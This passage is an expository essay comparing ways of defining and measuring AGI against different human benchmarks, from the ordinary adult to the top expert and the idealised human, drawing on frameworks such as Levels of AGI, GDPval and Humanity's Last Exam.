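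Other items have different standards. Some common-sense questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, are ones nearly every adult would get right. To get the points for quickly listing uses of a pencil, a model only has to match a typical well-educated adult. It must also make a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which few people could do even with help. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this task has no direct human equivalent, but include it because they think turning ideas into images is an important part of intelligence.

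The reference human therefore changes from item to item. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, not merely someone with a college degree. They aimed to describe abilities that well-educated people often have, without combining the specialist knowledge of all such people. But each ability can be common even if few people, or none, would pass in all ten domains. By the argument of *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, this definition is too strict, since most humans would clearly fail it.

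The modest wording can also make claims seem supported when the test itself wouldn't support them. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up under definitions based on task performance, but not under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, even though "well-educated adult" is their phrase. A claim about "many tasks" can leave out the ones a system can't do, but on their test a single failure keeps the score below 100%. Aguilera Briones scored everything alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't settle whether newer systems are AGI.

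### Measuring a real sample of adults

The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues replaces the imagined well-educated adult with a representative sample of real adults who have finished upper secondary school. This benchmark is much closer to an ordinary adult, but it leaves out many people, especially in countries where few adults have finished secondary school.

Under the framework, researchers test the AI system on a large set of tasks, give the same tasks to the human sample, and work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. They do this separately for ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several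 of these.

Burnell and colleagues want each task to isolate a particular ability as far as possible. They also want several tasks in different formats for each faculty, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI, while others should test the limits of human ability. An independent organisation should check the tasks and the results.

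Matching the test conditions can't make the comparison perfectly equal. A language model receives text directly, for example, while a person has to see and recognise the words. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Tools are a harder problem, because a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet. Giving people the same search engine makes the contest fairer, but it still doesn't make the quiz a test of memory.

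The result is a profile of ten percentiles instead of one total score. If a system is below the median in even one faculty, Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. If it is above the median in all ten, it should do well in many situations. At the 99th percentile in all ten, it would match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further checks because no sample includes the full range of human ability. They describe these as possible profiles and don't say which one would make a system an AGI.

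So far this is only a plan. The paper's three example profiles describe imaginary systems, and good tests are still scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues also caution that AI systems can give very different answers when they repeat a task, so a small difference between a machine and the human median may mean nothing.

### What the two schemes would miss

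The ten-domain test is good at finding abilities that a system lacks altogether, but less good at showing how close the system is to a person. A model that improved from the 50th to the 89th percentile on Raven's matrices would gain no points, and a model better than every human would get the same score as one at the 90th percentile. Burnell and colleagues' percentiles would show both differences, up to the point where the machine beats everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

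But percentiles can hide a missing ability if researchers average the tasks within a faculty. Suppose the memory score is the average of two tests, one on facts about the world and one on what happened yesterday. A system that scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second averages 50, which beats a person who scores 45 on both, even though the system can't remember a conversation from the day before. Burnell and colleagues mention simple averaging as one option and suggest that more sophisticated statistical models might be more informative. The ten-domain test would reveal this failure because storing new memories is a separate domain.

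The schemes could also disagree about the same product. A very able but slow system would lose points on the ten-domain test, where speed counts for 10%. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed too, but separately from the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. An assistant might also remember users by saving notes to a file. Burnell and colleagues would test it with the file if the file came built in. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools from their memory tests, so a grader would have to decide whether the file counted as memory or as an external tool.

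Both schemes can miss a weakness that nobody thought to test. Todd expects that even 100% on the ten-domain test wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark.

Legg's test for minimal AGI is partly a response to this problem. In the Google DeepMind interview, he proposes starting with perhaps thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known. A system that fails any of them is not an AGI. If it passes them all, a team of people gets a month or two to find another cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. They may look inside the system and try whatever they like. If they find even one such task, the system fails. If they find none, Legg would call it an AGI for most practical purposes. He suggested much the same test in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he allowed that a failure might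 exist even if nobody could find it.

This search could find gaps that a fixed set of tests would miss, and it doesn't require the system to match a genius. But the team still has to agree on what people can typically do. For example, failing to learn the basic rules of chess from a page of instructions should count as a failure, because most adults could learn them this way. If the system learned the rules but played badly, it would be no worse than most adults.

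## The skilled professional and the top expert as benchmarks

The main argument for a professional benchmark is that most paid work goes to people who have trained for it, so a machine can replace them only if it is about as good as a trained person. A hospital choosing a surgeon, for example, compares candidates with other surgeons, and it would judge a surgical robot the same way. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* accordingly asks whether an AI can "hold down a job".

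The argument about danger is similar. An AI that knows as much chemistry as the average adult is little help to someone who wants to make a poison, but one that knows as much as a professional chemist could help a lot.

A test of work also avoids rewarding deception such as simulated human typing errors, which no employer wants. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* notes that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, needed such errors to fool the judges.

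### Jobs as the test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal at length. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they can do acceptably measures progress. His sample of jobs included financial examiner, computer programmer and marriage counsellor, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. He expected some colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those, and he asked what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

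The reference human in this test changes with the job. The Foresight Institute notes that almost anyone can start some of the jobs on the list straight away, while others take years of training. The machine therefore has to match an ordinary adult at washing dishes and a professional at examining accounts. This avoids the oddity in Müller and Bostrom's definition, which compared the machine with a "typical human" even in professions that a typical human can't practise.

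Nilsson's standard is lower than it looks in one respect, because "acceptably" means well enough to keep the job. Even the weakest accountant a firm will employ meets it in accounting. But the test covers an enormous range of work, and MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls it even more demanding than Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university, attend classes and earn a degree. That ranking seems right, because a degree doesn't prepare someone for jobs such as repairing small engines.

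### OpenAI's definition and its gaps

The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires less breadth than Nilsson's test ("most" work) but more skill ("outperform").

The charter doesn't say which humans the systems must outperform, and a system could beat the average adult at accounting long before it beat the average accountant. Five years later, Sam Altman made a comparison with a median human whom one could hire as a coworker, which suggests a fairly modest standard, but his remark isn't part of the charter.

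"Most" is also ambiguous, because work can be counted by jobs, hours or pay. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 70 do physical jobs for $30,000 a year each and 30 do desk jobs for $100,000 each. An AI system that outperforms all the desk workers and none of the others outperforms humans at 30% of the work if work is counted by jobs. If it is counted by pay, the figure is 59%, because the desk workers earn $3.0 million of the $5.1 million total.

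The answer in this example depends on whether physical work counts. Nilsson clearly meant to include it. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world when it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether physical work is included.

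Some work, such as serving on a jury, is open only to humans or is valuable partly because a human does it. AI Impacts recommends leaving such advantages out of the comparison, but the charter has no such rule.

The set of valuable work also changes as machines improve. If a machine translates documents for almost nothing, the price of translation falls, and translation makes up a smaller part of the economy. People move to work that the machine can't do. A system could therefore outperform humans at most of the work people were paid for in 2018 and still not meet the definition if it refers to the current year's work.

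Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adjust the charter's wording in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work "at or above human level", so matching humans is enough. They also emphasise task performance rather than pursuing goals autonomously. A system that drafts excellent contracts but needs a lawyer to tell it what to do next could therefore satisfy their definition more easily than the charter's definition.

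OpenAI has described AGI in more than one way. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* calls AGI "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer statement of principles focuses less on a future AGI and more on present concerns.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, tried to replace the single threshold with a scale in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate AI systems by performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning how many kinds of task they can do that well. Generality has two values, narrow and general, and performance has six levels.

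| Level | Standard | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, a chess computer |
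| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system is rated at the highest level whose standard it meets on *most* cognitive tasks, so a "Competent AGI" may be superhuman at some things and poor at a few others. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, and no general system had yet reached level 2, Competent. The models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at mathematics or factual accuracy.

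From level 2 to level 4, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. On a test of English writing, for example, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Without this rule, the percentiles would reflect how rare a skill is more than how good the machine is at it.

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen adults take a programming test, and 60 of them are professional programmers. An AI system beats 900 of the 1,000, which puts it at the 90th percentile of all adults. But if those 900 include only 10 of the professionals, the system is at about the 17th percentile of professional programmers, which makes it worse than most of the people it might replace.

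The gap widens as the skill gets rarer. If a share *s* of adults have a skill, and all of them do better than everyone who lacks it, then the median skilled person stands at this percentile of the whole population:

$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{s}{2}\right)$$

In the example, *s* is 0.06 for programmers, so the median programmer would be at the 97th percentile of all adults. If one adult in 10,000 can perform a certain operation, the median surgeon who performs it is at the 99.995th percentile. Outperforming 99% of adults at that operation would be no achievement, because at least 99% of adults have never learned it.

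A skilled adult need not be a professional. Hundreds of millions of people are fluent in English, and the median writer among them couldn't earn a living from writing. A system could match that person and be rated Competent without writing well enough for a newspaper. In surgery, nearly all skilled adults are professionals, so the same rating requires a much higher standard. Whoever applies the scale has to decide how much ability counts as skilled, and that decision raises or lowers the median.

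Morris and colleagues don't always keep to their own comparison group. They rate DALL-E 2, a 2022 image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but their rule requires an Expert system to outperform 90% of adults who can draw. Their way of showing that a system is not an AGI has the same problem. Like Legg's test for minimal AGI, it relies on what people can typically do, which is much closer to the ability of an ordinary adult than to that of a skilled one.

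On this scale, Morris and colleagues place Legg's earlier definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at Competent (level 2) and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional (level 4). But the charter's wording can fit anywhere from level 2 to level 4. A system that does better than the median worker at most jobs outperforms humans in one ordinary sense, yet it would be only Competent. To reach Exceptional, it must do better than 99% of people with the skill.

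Morris and colleagues expect large-scale job losses to become likely at the Expert level, and most of the concern about human extinction to arise at the top two levels. They warn that the order in which a system acquires its skills may also matter, since one that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous. An overall level is therefore a limited guide to safety, because a system that is Emerging at most tasks and Exceptional at one dangerous task would be rated "Emerging AGI".

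They do not propose a test. They expect that a system would have to pass a very high percentage of tasks at a given level, though probably not all, but they do not specify the figure.

### A test of professional work

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave AI models tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts whether they preferred the model's work or a professional's. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces.

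The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, they chose the five mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, can be done on a computer. Together, people in the chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

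Experienced workers then wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design. Of the 1,320 tasks, 220 are public. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, though a few very long ones probably raise that figure. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on the economic value of AI per unit of energy, gives a median of 2.34 hours for GDPval. It also introduces 83 further tasks, with a median of 4.0 hours, from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks.

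For the 220 public tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabeled work from the model and the human. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The resulting 1,980 comparisons per model took more than an hour each on average.

Graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did particularly well on layout and appearance, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. These results are from October 2025 and are a poor guide to the newest models.

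A system that wins or ties in 50% of comparisons is not quite at parity, because it loses more often than it wins unless there are no ties. If a machine and a person are equally good and graders call a tie in 20 of 100 comparisons, each should win 40 of the rest, so the machine wins or ties in 60%.

The experts in the comparison were also stronger than typical professionals. They had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, and the researchers selected them for professional recognition, promotions and management experience. Their employers had included Goldman Sachs, Boeing and Massachusetts General Hospital. A model that equalled them would probably be well above the median professional in their occupation, and so above the Competent level on these tasks.

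However, GDPval's tasks leave out much of what makes these jobs hard. Each request contains all the necessary context, and the model answers once, without asking questions or revising its work in response to feedback. The models did worse when they were given less context. The tasks also exclude physical work, proprietary software and communication with other people, although a lawyer may spend more time finding out what a client wants than drafting the document that GDPval would grade.

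The grading also has problems. Two human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so part of any score reflects the graders' tastes. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models overused dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A win rate also counts every loss equally, however serious the error. An assistant that does slightly better than a professional in 95 cases out of 100 and invents a figure in the other five gets a very high score, even though the invented figures could expose its employer to a lawsuit.

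Presentation also affected the result. Many of GPT-5's losses came from bad formatting, and instructing it to check its files carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points without changing its knowledge of the occupation.

### An exam that no expert could pass

Humanity's Last Exam tests academic knowledge rather than professional work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025. It has about 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly a thousand specialists, most of them university researchers. One question asks for a translation of an ancient Palmyrene inscription, and another concerns a small bone in hummingbirds. Every question has a definite answer that a computer or a grader can check.

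Question writers had to try their questions on leading AI models before submitting them, and only questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers. This selection partly explains why all the scores at launch in early 2025 were below 10%. Later models have scored far higher.

No specialist would come close to passing the whole exam. Suppose it had a hundred subjects of equal size, and a classicist got 80% of the questions on ancient languages right and all the others wrong. The classicist would score 0.8%. A model that got 10% in every subject would score more than twelve times as much overall, but would do far worse than each specialist in their own field.

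A high score is impressive, then, but it doesn't represent any actual person's level. Showing that a system is as good as an expert would require comparing its results in each subject with scores from experts in that subject. Even then, answering very obscure questions doesn't mean that a system can do an expert's job, which usually involves problems whose answers nobody has written down yet.

### Matching the best in every field

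For some purposes, the right benchmark is a top expert rather than a very good professional. A thousand competent mathematicians may never prove what a single outstanding one can, whereas the number of people that competent cooks can feed grows roughly in proportion to the number of cooks. If progress in a science depends mainly on its best people, then anyone forecasting how fast AI will speed it up needs to estimate when machines will match those people.

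The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines "top-human-expert-dominating AI" as a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is stricter than Morris and colleagues' Exceptional level in two ways. First, the system must match the top experts rather than the 99th percentile. Among a million lawyers, 10,000 are at or above that percentile, but only a handful are the best. Second, it must do so on virtually all tasks rather than most.

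According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it can, Hassabis said, "that would be AGI". He made the point less precisely in an earlier interview, excerpted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, where he observed that AI could play Go like a world champion and asked whether it could have *invented* Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

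General relativity is a good choice for testing originality because Einstein had so little evidence. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses the same example to argue that language models lack a mechanism for *abduction*, forming a new hypothesis to explain something. He accepts that they are good at finding patterns in data and are quickly getting better at formal proof. But a theory like Einstein's can't come from patterns in observations when there are hardly any. Hassabis's test would be a way to find out whether Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, is right.

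Running it would be difficult because the training text must contain nothing written after 1911, and one misdated textbook could give away the answer. Researchers have begun to train models on old text for other reasons. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a Polish model of this kind, describes two of the larger projects. Ranke-4B is a set of models with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words). TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913.

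*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which presents TypewriterLM, shows how hard it is to be sure that no later information has leaked into a model's training data. The researchers collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and asked models about them, treating a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign of leakage. The models mostly showed no knowledge of events after their cutoffs, but the researchers caution that these checks can't rule leakage out.

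These models are also weak. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that GPT-1900, an earlier model trained on text up to 1900, scored 23.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, which is about what guessing would achieve with four options. If such a model failed to discover general relativity, that would show very little, because it was trained on so much less text than a modern one. TypewriterLM was also trained only on English text, while Einstein and many of the physicists he learned from wrote in German.

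Hassabis treats deriving Einstein's equations as sufficient for AGI. This is hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same interview about what AI still lacks, that an AGI should be consistent across all cognitive tasks. A system might derive the equations and still be unable to follow the plot of a film.

A list of varied tasks deals with that problem. In December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list grew out of five tasks Marcus had proposed earlier, which Morris and colleagues discuss. It includes four of those in some form and omits the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

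The reference human varies across the ten tasks. Many ordinary adults can follow a new film, understand a new novel and learn an unfamiliar video game. Four tasks are work for professionals: writing accurate short biographies, writing legal briefs without invented cases, translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, though few programmers could do the last reliably. The final three are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays and make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries.

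A system can miss only two of the ten tasks, so it has to succeed at one or more of the three prize-level tasks. A machine that equalled a good professional at everything but never did anything outstanding would therefore fail to meet the terms of the bet.

### Are these standards for superintelligence?

Nearly everyone would fail the tests in the last few paragraphs. Only Einstein completed general relativity in the way Hassabis describes, and no one has ever been a top expert in virtually every field. Critics therefore say that these standards describe superintelligence. The LessWrong post on definitions that exclude most humans makes this complaint, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument that also makes it, holding that we shouldn't demand more of machines than of people.

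One reply is that a machine trained on so much should be held to a higher standard. A language model's training data contains far more physics, law and medicine than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a person had read all that and never had an original idea, we would suspect they had memorised it without understanding much.

This reply is a good reason to use different tests, but not to require genius. The worry is that the system relies on memory, and a test can rule that out without being extremely hard. Someone could invent a board game, explain the rules to the system and see whether it plays sensibly. Even Hassabis's historical method would work with easier targets, such as a minor result from 1912 that a capable physics student of the time could have found. A system could pass many tests like these without ever equalling Einstein, as could almost every physicist.

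A better defence of the high standard is that Einstein had a human brain, so "human-level" should include what he did. The top-expert standards would then be tests of what Legg calls full AGI, not minimal AGI, and a system that failed them could still be generally intelligent.

The professional benchmark has some of the same problems, though it sounds much more modest. A system that matched the median professional in every occupation would know more trades than any human being. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists other advantages it would have over people: it wouldn't tire, it could run faster on more computing power, and its owner could copy it along with everything it had learned. Copying a surgical program might take minutes, whereas training another surgeon takes years. A company with 10,000 copies of a system only as good as the median engineer, working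 through the night, could do things that no single engineer can.

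## The idealised human as the benchmark

An idealised human doesn't exist, so researchers can't test one as they could an ordinary adult, an accountant or a leading physicist. They have to infer its score by arguing how real people would do without some limit, such as tiredness, bias or ignorance.

Few people propose this benchmark openly, but it is easy to use without noticing. Anyone who decides that a machine can't do arithmetic because it got one sum wrong is comparing it with a person who never gets a sum wrong.

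### Four idealisations

Suppose a woman scores 70 out of 100 on an exam in law, statistics and bookkeeping. She lost 4 marks through slips, such as ticking the wrong box when she knew the answer, and 10 through bad reasoning that she would repeat if she took the exam again. She left the other 16 questions blank because she had never learned the material or ran out of time.

The mildest idealisation removes only the slips. The woman would then score 74, since she would still reason badly in the same places and know only what she knows now. A test with this baseline measures whether a machine has a person's abilities and can use them every time. Such a test is almost the reverse of the imitation game, in which a machine has to copy people's slips.

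A perfectly rational agent never breaks the rules of logic, probability or decision theory. With the woman's knowledge and time, it would score 84. A test with this baseline measures how well a machine follows formal rules, and most people do badly on such tests. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Few people choose correctly, so a machine could beat nearly everyone at puzzles like this and still fall short of perfect rationality.

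If the woman had unlimited time and knowledge but still made the same slips and reasoning errors, she would score 86, assuming she got all 16 blank questions right. This standard measures what a person could work out in principle, and it can be impossibly high. Someone with unlimited time could play perfect chess by checking every possible game, which no computer can do.

The last idealisation is an invented character, such as a film robot. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 tells an interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. Nobody can measure HAL's score on a test, because the scriptwriters decide what HAL gets right. A test based on HAL would measure how closely a machine matches their idea of a thinking computer. The philosopher Shannon Vallor says in Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* that a century of science fiction has trained people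 to expect AI to arrive as a "machine mind", and that the AI we have is quite different. If she is right, fictional robots may influence how people judge AI even though no researcher has chosen them as a benchmark.

### Competence and performance

The best argument for idealising is that a mistake doesn't always mean that an ability is missing. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between *competence*, what someone is able to do in principle, and *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it with a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake, despite knowing the past tense of "swim". Native speakers also struggle with sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", though they know all the grammar involved, because it is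 hard to keep track of so many unfinished clauses. Someone who speaks no Mandarin, by contrast, fails to understand it because they lack the knowledge.

Psychologists separate the two kinds of failure by designing tests that avoid the suspected obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

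Such tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This is much better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language than his failure to speak would have been.

Some people object that the word "knowledge" treats a machine as a person. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence without using that word. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

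The distinction between competence and performance is a good reason to use a person without lapses as the benchmark, because one night of bad sleep doesn't make anyone less intelligent in general. It is a weaker reason to use a person with unlimited knowledge, because someone who has never studied statistics lacks the competence itself.

### Do human errors show irrationality?

Whether the distinction supports a perfectly rational benchmark depends on why people reason badly. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists reported that people make systematic mistakes about logic and probability. If these mistakes reflect human competence, a perfectly rational agent is a different kind of thinker rather than a human without distractions.

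The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that experiments could not show that people are irrational. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, a reprint of a 1981 article, Cohen (2008) starts with the puzzling fact that the students who make reasoning mistakes in experiments come from the same group as the people who staff a modern civilisation's most sophisticated institutions. He also mentions a psychologist's remark that people couldn't drive cars unless they judged uncertainty fairly well.

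*Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) summarises and assesses Cohen's main argument that the rules of good reasoning can't differ from people's actual ability to reason, or their competence. People decide whether a rule is good by comparing it with their intuitions about particular arguments and adjusting one or the other until the two agree, a result philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. On Cohen's view, a theory of human competence starts from the same intuitions and so reaches the same rules. An answer marked wrong in an experiment must then have a cause other than faulty competence, such as a lapse of attention, a misunderstanding or an experimenter using the wrong rule.

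If Cohen is right, a perfectly rational agent is an ordinary person with the interference removed, so the standard is a human one. But many gamblers wrongly feel that black is due after a long run of red, and some would still feel it even after careful reflection. Cohen would have to accept their rule as a good one or explain why their intuitions don't count.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested the claim that such errors are random lapses. If they were, someone who got one puzzle wrong would be no more likely than anyone else to get the next one wrong. Stanovich and West gave university students a range of reasoning tasks, including Wason's cards, and found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between scores on different tasks (0 means the scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly). Students who did badly on one task therefore tended to do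 badly on others.

They also checked whether the students who made mistakes lacked the mental capacity to avoid them. The students' combined score on seven tasks correlated 0.55 with their scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, so capacity probably explains some of the errors. But some students with modest SAT scores gave the right answers, and overconfidence was almost unrelated to ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* gives correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and various similar tasks, which is low enough for many intelligent people to reason badly.

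Stanovich and West were suspicious of the claim that experimenters use the wrong rules, because critics make it only about tasks that most people get wrong.

These correlations are modest, so lapses and misunderstandings may still explain many individual errors. But lapses don't explain why someone falls for the same kind of trick in test after test. A benchmark that removes this tendency doesn't compare machines with human competence.

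### Fair tests for machines

Firestone thinks researchers should test machines as psychologists test infants and chimpanzees, by removing obstacles that could hide an ability before deciding that it is missing. He is mainly interested in whether machines process information as people do, but his method also applies to tests of what machines can achieve. He gives three ways to make comparisons between humans and machines fairer, with examples from computer vision.

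One way to compare machines and people fairly is to give the machine human limits. A neural network receives the exact value of every pixel in an image, while a person looks at a screen through imperfect eyes. Changes that are too small for people to see can make a network call a cat a dog, and some researchers took this as evidence that machines and people see in completely different ways. In one experiment, researchers passed the images through a model of the human retina before the networks saw them. The changes needed to fool the networks then made the cat look like a dog to people as well, at least when they saw it only briefly.

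Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. A network that had to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no option for "none of these", once labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people a similarly restricted choice, participants chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison between people and neural networks sometimes requires different test materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined only gradually on the same patches, but the researchers had chosen those patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

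Some failures remain after these adjustments. Nine networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Poor eyesight couldn't explain why the machines did worse than people, and both chose between the same two answers. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep.

The researchers who ran that experiment thought the networks failed because their design had no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. However, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback may not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. One network's failure on a fair test therefore does not show that every network of the same design would fail.

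Tests like these measure competence, meaning what a machine can do in good conditions. That is the better standard for deciding whether a system is generally intelligent, but performance, meaning what the system actually does, is a better guide to whether people can rely on it. An airline, for example, needs its pilots to land safely, not just to know how.

### An inflated picture of human thought

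The main objection to using an idealised human as the benchmark is that people tend to idealise only the human side of the comparison. In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced the term *anthropofabulation* for judging nonhumans by an exaggerated picture of human thought. He applies it to AI in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021). He traces the exaggerated picture to introspection and cultural tradition, which lead people to believe that they reason dispassionately and understand their own motives. A lot of psychological research casts doubt on both beliefs.

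This bias has affected experiments on animals. Some researchers compared children tested on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees tested behind a plastic screen with a stranger. People who assume that human thinking needs no help from its surroundings can easily overlook this difference.

Buckner disputes the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people do. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, contains 14 million labelled pictures, while an infant seems to learn about a toy from a single encounter. But human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with the toy provides at least 6,000 views. The brain may then replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner therefore counts the encounter as tens of thousands of training examples.

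This is a generous count, because thousands of nearly identical views of one toy probably teach much less than photographs of thousands of different toys. The program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games of Go against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Lee would have had to replay each game 2,000 times in his head to match that. Buckner is right that the infant's encounter shouldn't be counted as one example, but machines may still need more data than people.

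He also warns that critics can keep raising the standard. Each time a machine meets a benchmark, they can adopt a stricter idea of "real" intelligence, until the standard reaches or even exceeds the upper limit of human ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism is being too quick to see human traits in a machine. The other error, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called *anthropodenial*, includes holding machines to standards that people wouldn't meet either.

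### The same mistake in a person and a machine

In the sentence "The keys that the guard beside the door carries ___ heavy", the missing word is "are", but a person in a hurry may write "is" because "guard" and "door" are both singular. If a native speaker and a language model each write "is" in 15 of 100 such sentences, they have performed equally well. Anyone who says that the speaker knows the rule and got distracted, while the model has never learned it, is comparing the model's actual score of 85 with an idealised human score of 100. This comparison makes the model look 15 points worse than the speaker, although both scored 85.

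*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this bias in grammar tests, where researchers may expect a network to be almost perfect before they call it competent, but ignore people's errors. It suggests two ways to be more consistent. If some other process inside the model interferes with the model's grammar, it may be reasonable to discount some of its errors, as we do with people's. Alternatively, people's competence may be closer to their performance than linguists usually assume, in which case people's errors should count too.

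Millière and Rathkopf discuss an unequal comparison between people and language models. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of clauses than the people had faced.

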